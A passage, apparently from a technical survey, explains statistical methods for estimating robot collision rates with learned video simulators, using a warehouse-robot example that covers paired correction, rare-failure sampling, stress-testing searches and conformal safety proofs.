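where the bars denote averages. With $\lambda=1$ it is the formula above. In the example, the simulated failure rate was 0.33% in the paired scenes and 0.5% in the 10,000 others. The paired scenes were probably a little easier than usual, so the formula raises the real rate of 1%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the same idea under a newer name, correcting many machine predictions with a few trustworthy labels. The original version has $\lambda=1$, and a later one, PPI++, chooses the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance.

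Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive that smallest variance. For a failure rate it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_\lambda)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\Big(1-\frac{N}{n+N}\,\rho^2\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes of the same runs. Real trials alone have a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. If there are far more rollouts than pairs, the factor in brackets is close to $1-\rho^2$, so $n$ pairs count for $n/(1-\rho^2)$ real runs. This is their effective sample size.

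Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to calculate $\rho$ for yes-or-no outcomes. In the notation of the warehouse example, with failure sensitivity $s$,

$$\rho=\frac{p\,(s-q)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}.$$

The company's earlier estimates were $p=1.0\%$, $q=0.5\%$ and $s=0.4$, which give a $\rho$ of about 0.56. Its 300 real runs therefore count for about 440. At $\rho=0.9$ they would count for about 1,580, but the simulator and judge would have to report 90% of real collisions instead of 40%, with no more false alarms than now. If they also raised false alarms in 5% of harmless deliveries, $\rho$ would be only 0.36 and the 300 runs would count for about 345. (These figures assume unlimited rollouts. With 10,000, the 440 becomes about 430 and the 1,580 about 1,400.)

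Chance also limits $\rho$. Suppose that 5% of starting frames show a person near a blind corner, that these deliveries have a 20% risk of collision, and that other deliveries have no risk. Even in a perfect simulator, the person would step out at random, so many simulated collisions would happen in different deliveries from the real ones. The correlation would be 0.19, and 300 real runs combined with the simulator would give an estimate as precise as 311 real runs alone. Averaging many rollouts from each starting frame would raise the correlation to 0.44, and the 300 runs would then be equivalent to about 370. The company's figure of 0.56 may therefore be too high for randomly drawn deliveries, because it relies on a sensitivity from staged ones.

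### A high correlation between controllers is not enough

Most papers on video world models report correlations between real and simulated success rates, rather than between the outcomes of individual paired trials. *GigaWorld-1*, for example, uses the correlation between these rates across controllers, saved versions, tasks or conditions as its central measure. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 over 12 combinations of controller and task. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) has 300 paired trials for each of seven controllers, but calculates its correlation from the seven averages.

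Averaging removes most of the run-to-run variation that $\rho$ measures. A simulator could give three controllers their exact real failure rates of 10%, 30% and 50% but place the failures in random scenes. The correlation between simulated and real failure rates across the controllers would then be 1, but $\rho$ would be 0 for each controller, and the simulated runs would not make an estimate from 300 real runs any more precise. Pooling the runs of all three would give a $\rho$ of about 0.13 only because some controllers fail more often than others, so the company should calculate $\rho$ separately for each controller.

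*PiL-World* (2026) already has a suitable design because it starts each real run and its generated counterpart from the same observation, with the same instruction and controller. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) instead compares its simulated success rates with published real averages. The average gap was 15.1 percentage points, and the paper describes this as calibration at the level of controllers rather than agreement between paired runs.

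### Tests on robots and cars

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the correction on a robot arm picking up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made 3D models of about 120 real objects and ran two controllers in reality and in ManiSkill3, a conventional physics simulator. Each evaluation used 60 paired objects and up to 700 or 2,100 additional simulated ones. Each run received a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers averaged the simulated scores from 20 starting positions close to each real one.

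| Controller | $\rho$ | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last row, the robot nearly always succeeded, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. The differences varied twice as much as the real scores, and adding them made the estimate worse. *Prediction-Powered Inference* also warns that real data alone can do better when the predictions are poor or too few.

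The savings in the first row are smaller than expected from the variances. The 60 pairs should have counted for more than 100 real objects, but a saving of 25% means they counted for about 80. Badithela and colleagues used intervals that are valid for any number of trials and assume only that the scores are bounded, which makes the intervals wider.

Their experiment also shows how hard it is to sample both sets of scenes from the same distribution. The additional simulated objects came from a public repository, because no large collection pairs real objects with matching 3D models. With four starting positions, π0 had an average simulated score of 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the repository's. Because of this gap, the formula lowers the estimate from the real average of 0.825 to about 0.78. That may be a fair estimate for objects like those in the repository, but it is too low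 for the real objects the researchers tested.

For cars, *Sim2Val* estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle. It paired 138 real drives through intersections with neural reconstructions of the same scenes, using the same driving software, and added 781 simulated drives. The paired values had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance fell by 83%. Without the simulator, the same precision would have required 807 real drives. With such a high correlation, the number of simulated drives limited the reduction. Even at $\rho=1$, the variance could not have fallen by more than 85%.

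The same simulator might not be as useful for estimating a collision rate. The distance to other vehicles probably depends mostly on the recorded traffic, which a reconstruction copies, whereas whether a collision happens may depend on a difference of a few centimetres.

In the same paper, the result was much weaker for a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. The correlation over 200 pairs was 0.07, and the variance fell by only 0.3%. The researchers then used 50 of the pairs to train a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate, so the variance was just 6% lower than with 200 real trials alone. That reduction is equivalent to about 12 extra trials. Luo and colleagues equate the benefit to 38% more real tests, but they don't count the 50 pairs used for training.

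### How many pairs, and which scenes

As a rule of thumb, the number of real trials falls by a share of $\rho^2$. Suppose the new program's real failure rate is 0.5%, and the company wants an 80% chance of showing that it differs from 1%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. It needs about 1,560 real deliveries without a simulator. The sample-size formula by Chen, Guo and Li reduces this to about 1,190 pairs with 10,000 rollouts. (At a failure rate of 0.5%, $\rho$ is 0.52 rather than 0.56, because false alarms make up a larger share of the reported collisions.)

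The company should draw the pairs at random from ordinary deliveries before it looks at any simulated results, and spread them over different days, robots and staff. Gao and colleagues warn that robot trials can be correlated when they share set-ups or operators. As a result, 300 deliveries by one robot in one afternoon may contain much less information than 300 independent ones.

Deliberately chosen scenes bias the correction unless the company accounts for how it chose them. Suppose that 5% of deliveries pass a person at a blind corner. The company tests 150 of these and 150 others, and counts 6 more real collisions than simulated ones, all at the corners. A simple average gives a difference of 2 percentage points, which raises the simulated collision rate of 0.5% to a corrected rate of 2.5%. But the difference is 4 points at the corners and zero elsewhere, so the weighted difference is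 $0.05\times4=0.2$ points and the corrected rate is 0.7%. The uncertainty is still large, because the simulator could miss collisions in almost 2% of ordinary deliveries and still miss none in a sample of 150.

*Sim2Val* acknowledges that developers tend to collect interesting or dangerous scenes, which violates its assumption of random sampling. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) combines control variates with deliberate, weighted sampling. It also advises against relying on a single substitute model, since the model may differ too much from the vehicle under test.

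### When to stop

An ordinary 95% interval is valid when the company fixes the number of trials in advance. If the company instead recalculates the interval after every delivery and stops as soon as the upper end falls below 1%, the upper end has many chances to fall below 1% by luck, which raises the risk of a wrong verdict.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid this problem with an imaginary series of bets. To test whether the failure rate could be $m$, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake $b_t$ before each real delivery. The outcome $y_t$ then multiplies the wealth by

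$$1+b_t\,(y_t-m).$$

If the failure rate is $m$, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The company can therefore rule out $m$ as soon as the wealth reaches 20, however many times it has checked the results. The company uses the simulator only to choose the stakes, so a poor simulator makes the wealth grow more slowly and the interval wider, but the 5% limit still holds.

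For example, suppose the company wants to rule out $m=1\%$ by betting against collisions. With the largest possible stake, the wealth reaches 20 after 299 deliveries without a collision, but a single collision reduces it to zero. With half that stake, reaching 20 takes 595 deliveries without a collision, and each collision halves the wealth, which takes about 138 more deliveries to recover. If the simulator predicts a very low failure rate, the company has a reason to choose a larger stake.

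On synthetic data and real robot tests, Chen and Weng's intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of the methods they compared against, and 32% narrower with at most 30 trials. The comparison left out methods without a coverage guarantee, such as the t-test, which sometimes gave narrower intervals. Their method doesn't need matched pairs of real and simulated trials, which helps when nobody can recreate a real starting scene in the simulator. Pairs are easier to create with a video world model because it starts from the real camera frame.

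Similar methods exist for choosing between controllers. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), stopping early took 25–35% fewer trials than running a fixed number, and partial-credit scores could reduce the number further. *AnyRank* (2026) extends the approach to ranking several controllers and can use a world model's results as a starting point.

### After an update

The average difference between simulated and real results applies only to the combination of control program, simulator, judge and warehouse for which it was measured. If one of these changes, the company has to repeat some of the work, and how much depends on which one changed.

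| Change | Real half of the pairs | Simulated half and further rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained simulator | Reusable, unless the recordings went into the training | Run again |
| New judge | Reusable, if the real outcomes do not depend on the judge | Label again |
| New control program | Run again | Run again |
| New layout or floor | Run again | Run again from new starting frames |

The company should therefore keep the first frame and the outcome of every real trial, so that it can recalculate the correction after a simulator update without running new real trials.

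Results from old control programs can still help indirectly. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson et al., 2026) replaces the simulated outcome in the formula with a prediction from a neural network, which can be trained on any related data. The real trials of the new program correct for any bias in the network. One test, in which closed-loop simulation stood in for reality, used 1,000 results from each of five earlier versions of a driving program and 200 from the newest. The variance was 38.4% lower than with the 200 alone, equivalent to having about 325 results from the newest version. Using results from American roads to evaluate a program in Germany reduced the variance by 15–20%.

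The company can use the old results only to train the network. Both averages in the final estimate must come from the conditions in which the new program will operate. If the company put pairs from its old program into the difference term, it would correct for collisions that the simulator missed when the old program was driving, rather than the new one.

### Pairs that developers have already used

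Tuning the simulator on the paired trials can wrongly reduce the correction to zero. Suppose developers adjust the simulator until it reproduces all 3 real collisions in the 300 paired deliveries, but its failure rate over the 10,000 other deliveries stays at 0.5%. The real and simulated failure rates on the pairs now match, so the corrected rate stays at 0.5%, even if the real rate is 1%. The same can happen if developers revise the judge's instructions until its labels match the real outcomes of the paired deliveries.

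The company can avoid this by reserving some pairs for tuning and others for the estimate. Cross-fitting wastes fewer pairs. The company divides them into, for example, five groups, trains on four, calculates the difference on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been held out once. Retraining a large video model five times would take a lot of compute, but the company can leave that model unchanged and cross-fit only a small network that adjusts its output, as *X4Val* does with its predictor.

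### When almost no real run fails

The usual interval for the corrected rate assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed. With 300 pairs and rare collisions, it isn't. Suppose the real rate is 1.0% and the simulator and judge report 40% of collisions. The chance that the 300 pairs contain no missed collision is

$$(1-0.01\times0.6)^{300}\approx16\%.$$

If there are no false alarms either, every difference is zero, so the calculated uncertainty of the correction is also zero. The interval is then the one from the 10,000 rollouts alone, about 0.4% to 0.6%. The 300 real trials appear to confirm the simulator, although the real rate is about twice the simulated rate. False alarms would make the corrected rate even lower. A nominal 95% interval would therefore fall entirely below the true rate about one time in six.

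Badithela and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they used one simulator as a stand-in for reality. The share of control-variate intervals that contained the true value could fall as they added simulated runs. Their own intervals do not assume a normal distribution.

An exact count avoids the false confidence, but the simulator then contributes little here. With no missed collisions in 300 pairs, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed collisions is about 1.0%. Adding the 0.66% from the upper end of the simulated interval gives a limit of about 1.7%, whereas 300 real deliveries without a collision would support the claim on their own. Badithela and colleagues also offer a hedged version that calculates one interval with the simulator and another from the real trials alone, splitting the permitted error between them. This limits the loss when the simulator doesn't help,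 but the interval from real trials must then meet a stricter confidence level, so 300 deliveries without a collision would fall just short.

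## Estimating and finding rare failures

About 300 real deliveries without a collision can support a claim that the collision rate is below 1%. If a customer demands fewer than 1 collision in 10,000 deliveries, the warehouse company needs about 30,000 deliveries without a collision, or about 47,000 with one collision. At 200 deliveries a day, 30,000 would take five months, and the company would have to repeat them for every new version of the control program.

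This is why companies want simulators, but it also makes a simulator hard to check. The company needs at least 8 real collisions to show a failure sensitivity above two-thirds, which would take about 80,000 deliveries at a rate of 1 in 10,000. False alarms also matter more when collisions are this rare. If the simulator and judge report a collision in 0.1% of harmless deliveries, there are about ten false alarms for every real collision. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 safe real deliveries, all of which would also have to end safely in simulation.

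Even simulating enough runs takes a long time. Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, give the rule of thumb that a reasonable estimate needs at least 10 failures, which here means about 100,000 rollouts. Current video models take several minutes per rollout (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026, *STRESSDREAM*). At three minutes each, one machine would need about 200 days.

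### Small errors in the tail

A delivery's margin is the smallest gap between the robot and any person, with a negative value meaning a collision. Suppose margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The collision rate is the probability of a negative margin, which is 0.135%. A simulator that overstates every margin by 3 centimetres gives a rate of 0.048%, too low by a factor of 2.8. For a safer program, the same error makes the estimate too low by a larger factor.

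| Average margin | Real collision rate | Simulator overstates margins by 3 cm | Simulator has a spread of 9 cm instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 2.3% | 1.1% (factor 2.1) | 1.3% (factor 1.7) |
| 30 cm | 0.135% | 0.048% (factor 2.8) | 0.043% (factor 3.1) |
| 40 cm | 0.0032% | 0.00085% (factor 3.7) | 0.00044% (factor 7.2) |

In the last column, the simulator gets the average margin exactly right but slightly understates how much the margin varies. A network that makes people walk a little more predictably than they really do could have this fault. The fault would be easy to miss in ordinary deliveries, but it could make a program with an average margin of 40 centimetres look seven times as safe as it is.

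Engineers who calculate the failure probabilities of bridges and machines have the same problem with surrogate models, which are fast approximations of a slow simulation. Li and Xiu prove that a surrogate can be arbitrarily accurate and still give the wrong failure probability. In their simplest example, failure means a margin below zero, and the true margin is exactly zero for every input, so the system never fails. A surrogate that always predicts a margin of $-1/N$ gets closer to the truth as $N$ grows, but it still gives a failure probability of 100%. In another example, half of the inputs have a margin of exactly zero and the other half fail, so the true failure probability is 50%. Polynomial surrogates oscillate around zero on the first half, so they give a failure probability of about 75%, however small their average error becomes.

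Both examples are extreme because so many inputs lie exactly on the boundary between safe and failed. Usually almost none do, and the estimated failure probability then approaches the true value as the surrogate's error shrinks to zero. But a learned simulator's error never reaches zero, and the table shows how much an error of a few centimetres can matter.

### Running the true model near the boundary

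Li and Xiu propose a hybrid method. The engineer draws many random inputs and calculates the surrogate's margin for each. If the margin is further from zero than a threshold $\gamma$, the engineer accepts the surrogate's answer. If it is closer, the engineer runs the true model and uses that answer instead. Li and Xiu prove that this keeps the error in the failure probability below $\varepsilon$, apart from sampling error, if

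$$\gamma>\frac{e}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}},$$

where $e$ is the surrogate's root-mean-square error.

The guarantee requires many real runs when failures are rare. If the warehouse simulator's margins have an error of 1 centimetre and the company tolerates an error of 1 in 100,000 in the collision rate, the threshold $\gamma$ is about 3.2 metres. With an average margin of 40 centimetres, practically every delivery falls within that threshold and would have to be run for real. The formula covers the worst case for where the errors occur. A much smaller threshold is often enough, but the engineer usually doesn't know $e$ or where the errors are.

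Li and Xiu therefore also describe a version without a threshold. It sorts the inputs by how close they are to the boundary, runs the true model on the closest 100, then the next 100, and stops when the estimate no longer changes. In a test with a failure probability of about 0.36%, a good surrogate and 300 runs of the true model gave exactly the same answer as a million runs. With a cruder surrogate, the method stopped after 1,000 runs with its estimate still off by 0.25 percentage points, an error of about 70% of the correct value. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) points out that if too many inputs need the true model, the method takes nearly as much computation as sampling without a surrogate.

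In the warehouse, running the true model means staging the delivery on a test track. The simulator would have to output a margin rather than just "safe" or "failed", and *WorldFailBench* found that learned simulators are especially unreliable at the boundary between the two. The method also accepts any wide margin without checking it. If the simulator leaves out a forklift, the simulated robot passes through an empty aisle with plenty of room, so nobody stages that delivery.

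### Choosing the next run with AK-MCS

Active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation (AK-MCS) builds the surrogate while selecting the inputs on which to run the true model. Kriging, another name for Gaussian-process regression, gives a predicted margin $\mu$ for every input and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for that prediction. AK-MCS has five steps.

1. Describe each delivery by a few numbers, such as the robot's speed, its load and the person's distance, and draw a large population of deliveries in their natural proportions.
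2. Run the true model on a small number of them, for example 20.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to the results.
4. Calculate $U=|\mu|/\sigma$ for the whole population, run the true model where $U$ is smallest, and fit again.
5. Stop when $U$ is at least 2 everywhere. The estimated failure rate is the share of the population with a predicted margin below zero.

At $U=2$, the chance that a delivery is really on the other side of the boundary is 2.3%, according to *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023). This holds only if the prediction errors are normally distributed and $\sigma$ is the right size. *AK-MCS-C2* (Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, 2026) tested the rule on a problem where failures occur in several separate regions. After about 400 runs, the method's median estimate was still 25.7% too low. It missed whole failure regions because the Gaussian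 process predicted with low uncertainty that they were safe.

Jaber and colleagues replace $\sigma$ with intervals based on how badly the Gaussian process predicts each known result from the others. On the same problem, this brought the median error below 1% with 525 to 541 runs. They call the resulting limits on the failure probability "certified", which is too strong. The guarantee assumes that the known results are a random sample, but the method does not choose them at random. On one of their problems, intervals with a formal guarantee of 80% contained the true margin for only 74% of the inputs. Their stopping rule also allows a gap of 0.1 percentage points between the upper and lower limits. This gap works for their test problems, where between 0.2% and 7% of inputs fail, but it is ten times a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

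In a larger test, Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, ran several variants of this kind of search on problems with four known failure modes (separate ways of failing). In 198 of 1,660 runs, the estimated probability of at least one mode was off by more than a factor of two, and all 198 runs underestimated the total. This is partly expected, since every badly estimated mode was too low, but overestimates of the other modes could have offset the error and never did. Most of these runs used up their budget without meeting the stopping rule, and that failure would at least have warned the engineer. The other 17 met a rule meant to limit the error to 2%, but their estimates were 11% to 62% too low.

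AK-MCS also assumes that a few numbers describe a delivery and that similar deliveries have similar margins. Yeh used up to 100 numbers, whereas a single camera frame has hundreds of thousands. If chance determines whether a person steps out, even deliveries with the same description can have different margins. The term "true model" can also be misleading. The company could save a lot of computing time by using its video simulator as the true model, but it would then be estimating the simulated collision rate, with all of the simulator's errors.

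### Multi-fidelity importance sampling

A safer way to use an unreliable simulator is to let it choose the scenes but not decide their outcomes. Multi-fidelity importance sampling does this in two stages, which *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) sets out. The engineer first runs the cheap model on many random inputs, keeps those that fail, and fits a probability distribution $q$ to them. The engineer then draws $m$ new inputs $x_i$ from $q$, runs the accurate model on each, and calculates

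$$\hat p=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}I(x_i)\,\frac{\pi(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $I$ is 1 if the accurate model fails and $\pi$ is the natural distribution of inputs. The ratio $\pi/q$ gives less weight to failures in scenes that the engineer has tested more often than they naturally occur.

Suppose that 1% of deliveries pass a person at a blind corner, that 1% of those end in a collision, and that no other deliveries do. The real collision rate is then 1 in 10,000. The company learns from simulated collisions that the corners are risky, so it draws half of its 1,000 track trials from corner scenes and half from all deliveries. It can expect about 5 collisions. Corner scenes are about 50 times as common in this sample as in the warehouse, so each collision gets a weight of about 0.02, and the estimate is $5\times0.02/1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000. If the company drew every trial from all deliveries, it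 would need about 50,000 trials to expect 5 collisions.

According to *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018), the estimate is unbiased as long as $q$ includes every input that can naturally occur. Drawing half of the trials from all deliveries meets this condition. An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but the company runs the trials only once, and a single estimate can be far from the real rate. Suppose that half of the real collisions happen elsewhere and involve forklifts, which the simulator never shows. About 97.5% of the time, the 1,000 track trials will include no forklift collision, and the company will typically estimate 0.5 in 10,000, half the real rate. The other 2.5% of the time, a single forklift collision with a weight of 2 pushes the estimate to about 20 in 10,000. Cheng and Doostan (2025),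 in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, warn more generally that a poorly chosen $q$ can greatly increase the error.

The company also has to know $\pi$. If people stand at blind corners in 2% of deliveries and the company believes the figure is 1%, its estimate will be about half what it should be. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) adds a correction for the surrogate's errors to this kind of sampling, much like the paired correction with real trials. The corrected estimate is also unbiased, but the correction can't account for a kind of failure that never turns up in the accurate runs.

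### Searching for failures

If the company only wants to find failures, it can give up on estimating a rate and search directly. Adaptive stress testing is an established way of doing this in conventional simulators, and aircraft collision avoidance was one of its first uses. A search algorithm controls everything that normally happens by chance, such as when a person steps out or how slippery the floor is. It looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure, which means maximising

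$$\sum_t\log p(x_t)$$

over all such sequences, where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the event at step $t$. A collision that needs one person to step out (1 in 100) on a wet floor (1 in 50) has a probability of 1 in 5,000. One that needs three people to step out independently has a probability of 1 in a million, so the search prefers the first.

This requires a simulator in which each chance event has its own setting and a known probability. A video model has no setting for "person steps out". Most video models are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a video step by step. Once the starting scene and the sequence of actions are fixed, the noise alone determines what happens. In the driving model Vista, the noise consists of 921,600 numbers.

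StressDream, the method of Seo, Veer and colleagues, searches this noise for a video in which something goes wrong. The user describes the event in words, such as "a collision occurs". The system generates a video, and a vision-language model answers whether the event happens in it. The score is

$$\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no}),$$

and the system changes the noise in the direction that raises it, 20 times for driving and 10 times for robot arms. Without any restriction, this tends to produce noise unlike anything in training and videos with impossible events. A second term in the score therefore keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise.

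The clearest test of this second term used a small simulated car whose steering randomly reversed 20% of the time. Because the researchers knew the car's true dynamics, they could calculate which of 5,000 action sequences could end in failure. StressDream found most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms. Without the second term, it also produced failures that could not have happened.

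The researchers tested StressDream on recorded scenes of real driving, 100 with situations such as a pedestrian about to cross and 200 in which a collision was imminent. They compared it with best-of-N sampling, which uses the same amount of computation to generate random videos and keeps the highest-scoring one. StressDream's videos matched the described events better. On 100 failed robot-arm runs, StressDream raised the share of failures that appeared in simulation from 54% to 94%.

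The 94% is impressive, but the search was told which failure to look for, and a simulator that always showed a failure would score 100%. StressDream also produced failures for some runs that had succeeded in reality. The researchers argue that many of these runs were risky and had succeeded by luck. That may be true, but only repeated real runs could confirm it. Training provides some indirect support, since giving less weight to demonstrations that failed under the search raised a robot-arm controller's success rate from 39% to 71%.

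The most important result for a safety evaluator comes from the original Vista, which had not trained on collisions and could not show them. When StressDream steered it towards a collision, the other car vanished. Even with the search, its videos matched the description of a collision less well than random videos from a version trained on collisions. The paper presents this as evidence that the method does not invent implausible events. But "plausible" here means likely according to the video model, and a model not trained on collisions rates a disappearing car as more likely than a crash.

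Google DeepMind varied the starting scene instead of the noise in its red teaming, a deliberate search for unsafe behaviour. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the team generated pairs of a scene and an instruction, then used a language model to discard unsuitable ones. Each remaining scene had to contain a hazard and some ambiguity, such as two bottles when the instruction mentions only "the bottle". Resolving the ambiguity had to require both the image and the instruction. The team left out obviously dangerous instructions, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter could reject those without simulation.

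The team found unsafe behaviours including a gripper touching a person's hand and a laptop closing on a pair of scissors, and reproduced both with real props. But it doesn't report how many scenes it tried, how many simulated failures it tried to reproduce, or how many of those turned out to be false. The experiment therefore shows that the search can find real failures, but not how often the failures it finds are real.

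### What a search can and cannot prove

The company can confirm a simulated failure by staging the scene in the real world, but it can't check a search that finds nothing this way. The program may be safe, the search may have started in the wrong places, or the simulator may be unable to produce the failure. StressDream makes only small changes to the noise it starts from, so it may miss even a failure that the simulator can produce.

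The company can test its search by planting defects. Engineers could make ten faulty versions of the control program, for example one that ignores people on the left or one that brakes late with heavy loads, and check on the track that each causes collisions. If the search finds 8 of the 10, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is about 49%. This bound applies only to defects like the planted ones, and engineers can only plant defects they have thought of. The search results also don't give a collision rate, because the search doesn't sample scenes in proportion to how often they occur.

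### Separating real failures from artefacts

An artefact is an event caused by a fault in the simulator, like the object that appeared from nowhere during a grasp in DeepMind's simulator. The company can identify obvious artefacts by watching the seconds before a collision. If a shelf moves or a person suddenly appears in the middle of an aisle, the control program may not be at fault. The company can then repeat the scene with other random seeds. A collision that happens with many seeds is unlikely to come from a chance fault in one video, although an error the network has learned would also repeat.

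For the remaining collisions, the company can separately test whether the program would give the same commands in reality and whether those commands would cause a collision. To test the commands, it rebuilds the scene on the track and feeds real camera images to the program while the robot stands still. This tests only the program's first reaction, because the images don't change as they would if the robot were moving. To test the consequences, the company has a robot carry out the commands from the simulation next to a dummy. If the program reacts differently to the real images, the generated images are probably inaccurate. If the program gives the same commands but the robot stops in time, the simulator probably models braking incorrectly.

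One safe trial doesn't prove that a simulated collision was an artefact. If the real scene ends in a collision 20% of the time, there is about a one-in-three chance that five trials will all end safely. It takes 14 safe trials to rule out a 20% risk with 95% confidence.

If the list of simulated failures is long, the company can stage a random sample of them. If 12 of 20 turn out to be real, the confirmed share is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%. The other 8 show the developers where the simulator goes wrong. Picking the 20 most convincing videos instead would probably make the list look more reliable than it is.

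Artefacts can also hide failures, and these are harder to find because people rarely review runs that end safely. In the vanishing car example, a judge who saw only the end of the video would see an empty road and label the run as safe. The company should also review a sample of the runs labelled safe, starting with those in which a person or vehicle near the robot disappeared.

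## Safety proofs that rely on a learned model

A proof can show that no collision is possible, at least inside the model, which a search for failures cannot do. A verifier (a program that checks such proofs) takes a whole region of starting states and calculates, step by step, every state the system could reach from it, rather than simulating one delivery at a time. If none of these states is unsafe, no delivery that starts in the region can end in a collision in the model.

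### How model error enters the proof

Suppose the warehouse robot is described only by its sideways distance from the middle of the aisle. The robot touches a shelf at 30 centimetres on either side, and every delivery starts within 10 centimetres of the middle. The learned model predicts that the robot keeps its sideways position. The reachable set therefore stays within 10 centimetres of the middle, so the proof holds for runs of any length.

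Now suppose the real position can differ from the prediction by up to $e$ at each step. To cover the real robot, the verifier must enlarge the reachable set $R_t$ by $e$ every time:

$$R_{t+1}=\{\hat f(x)+w\;:\;x\in R_t,\ |w|\le e\},$$

where $\hat f$ is the model's prediction. With $e=5$ centimetres, the set reaches 15, 20, 25 and then 30 centimetres from the middle. The proof fails at the fourth step.

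A failed proof doesn't mean that the robot will hit a shelf. A collision would require the largest possible error, in the same direction, four times in a row. But a verifier given only $e$ can't rule this out.

Steering helps. If the control program removes a fifth of the sideways distance at each step, the half-width of the set follows $r_{t+1}=0.8\,r_t+e$ and never exceeds 25 centimetres, so the proof holds for any run length. With $e=7$ it fails at the eighth step. (This is the Lipschitz growth of compounding error, with a factor of 0.8.)

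### Getting the error bound from real deliveries

Nobody can measure a learned model's worst error over all possible states, but conformal prediction gives an error bound $e$ that holds with a stated probability. The method scores each delivery by the model's largest one-step error. With 99 held-out real deliveries, $e$ is the 95th smallest score, and the model's error on the next delivery has at least a 95% chance of staying within $e$ at every step. If the proof succeeds with this $e$, that delivery has at least a 95% chance of ending safely.

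A separate error bound for each step is also valid, but the permitted failure probabilities add up, as *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) describes. For all the bounds to hold over 100 steps with 95% probability, each must hold with 99.95% probability, which takes at least 1,999 deliveries. Only 19 are needed when a single bound is set from the largest error in each delivery. Ma and colleagues weight the steps before taking the largest error, so that big errors late in a run don't loosen the bound for the early steps.

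The stated probability is an average over all the sets of deliveries the company might have collected. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this from a guarantee for the one bound the company computed. For the company's 1% claim, if it collects 99 deliveries and sets $e$ to the largest error seen, the error will exceed $e$ in an average of 1% of future deliveries. But there is a 37% chance that the true share for this particular $e$ is above 1%. The company would need 299 deliveries to reduce that chance to 5%.

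This is also the number of collision-free deliveries the company would need to support the claim without a model. If the proof holds, every delivery that stays within $e$ is safe, so the company could have counted safe deliveries instead. For the same control program under the same conditions, the proof adds no evidence of safety beyond the deliveries used to calibrate it. It becomes useful only if the company has another reason to trust $e$, such as a physical limit on how far a robot can slide.

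### Why a new controller breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction requires the calibration deliveries and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any probabilities. Independent deliveries under the same conditions meet this requirement. In an example from *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), people crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with people crossing in front of one that accelerates. According to *When Environments Shift* (2026), changes in traffic density and visibility can also break exchangeability.

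The guarantee can fail completely. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a system in which positive commands move the simulated system away from a dangerous boundary but move the real one towards it. The first controller always gives the same small negative command, so every real run is safe, and these runs yield a correct error bound. The second controller uses that bound as a safety margin. To stay away from the boundary in the model, it gives large positive commands, which drive the real system across the boundary. The probability of a safe run falls from 1 to 0. The model's error also grows with the size of the command, so no run of the second controller stays within the bound.

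Their repair adds an allowance for the change of controller. If $q$ is the bound measured under the old controller, the new margin $r$ must satisfy

$$r\ge q+\beta_T\,\lVert\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\rVert,$$

where the last factor is the largest difference between the two controllers' commands. The constant $\beta_T$ grows exponentially with the run length $T$, so over long runs the formula may permit only tiny changes. It also needs a lot of data: for a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence, it gives no bound at all with fewer than about 15,000 runs.

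An evaluator can avoid this problem more easily than a designer can, because the company can freeze the control program before it collects the calibration deliveries.

### Proofs for controllers that use a camera

A control program that acts on images is harder to verify, because the verifier must account for every image the camera could produce from a set of positions. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera with a small network that turns a physical state, such as an angle and a speed, into a 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image. Known equations describe the motion, so the camera model is the only learned part.

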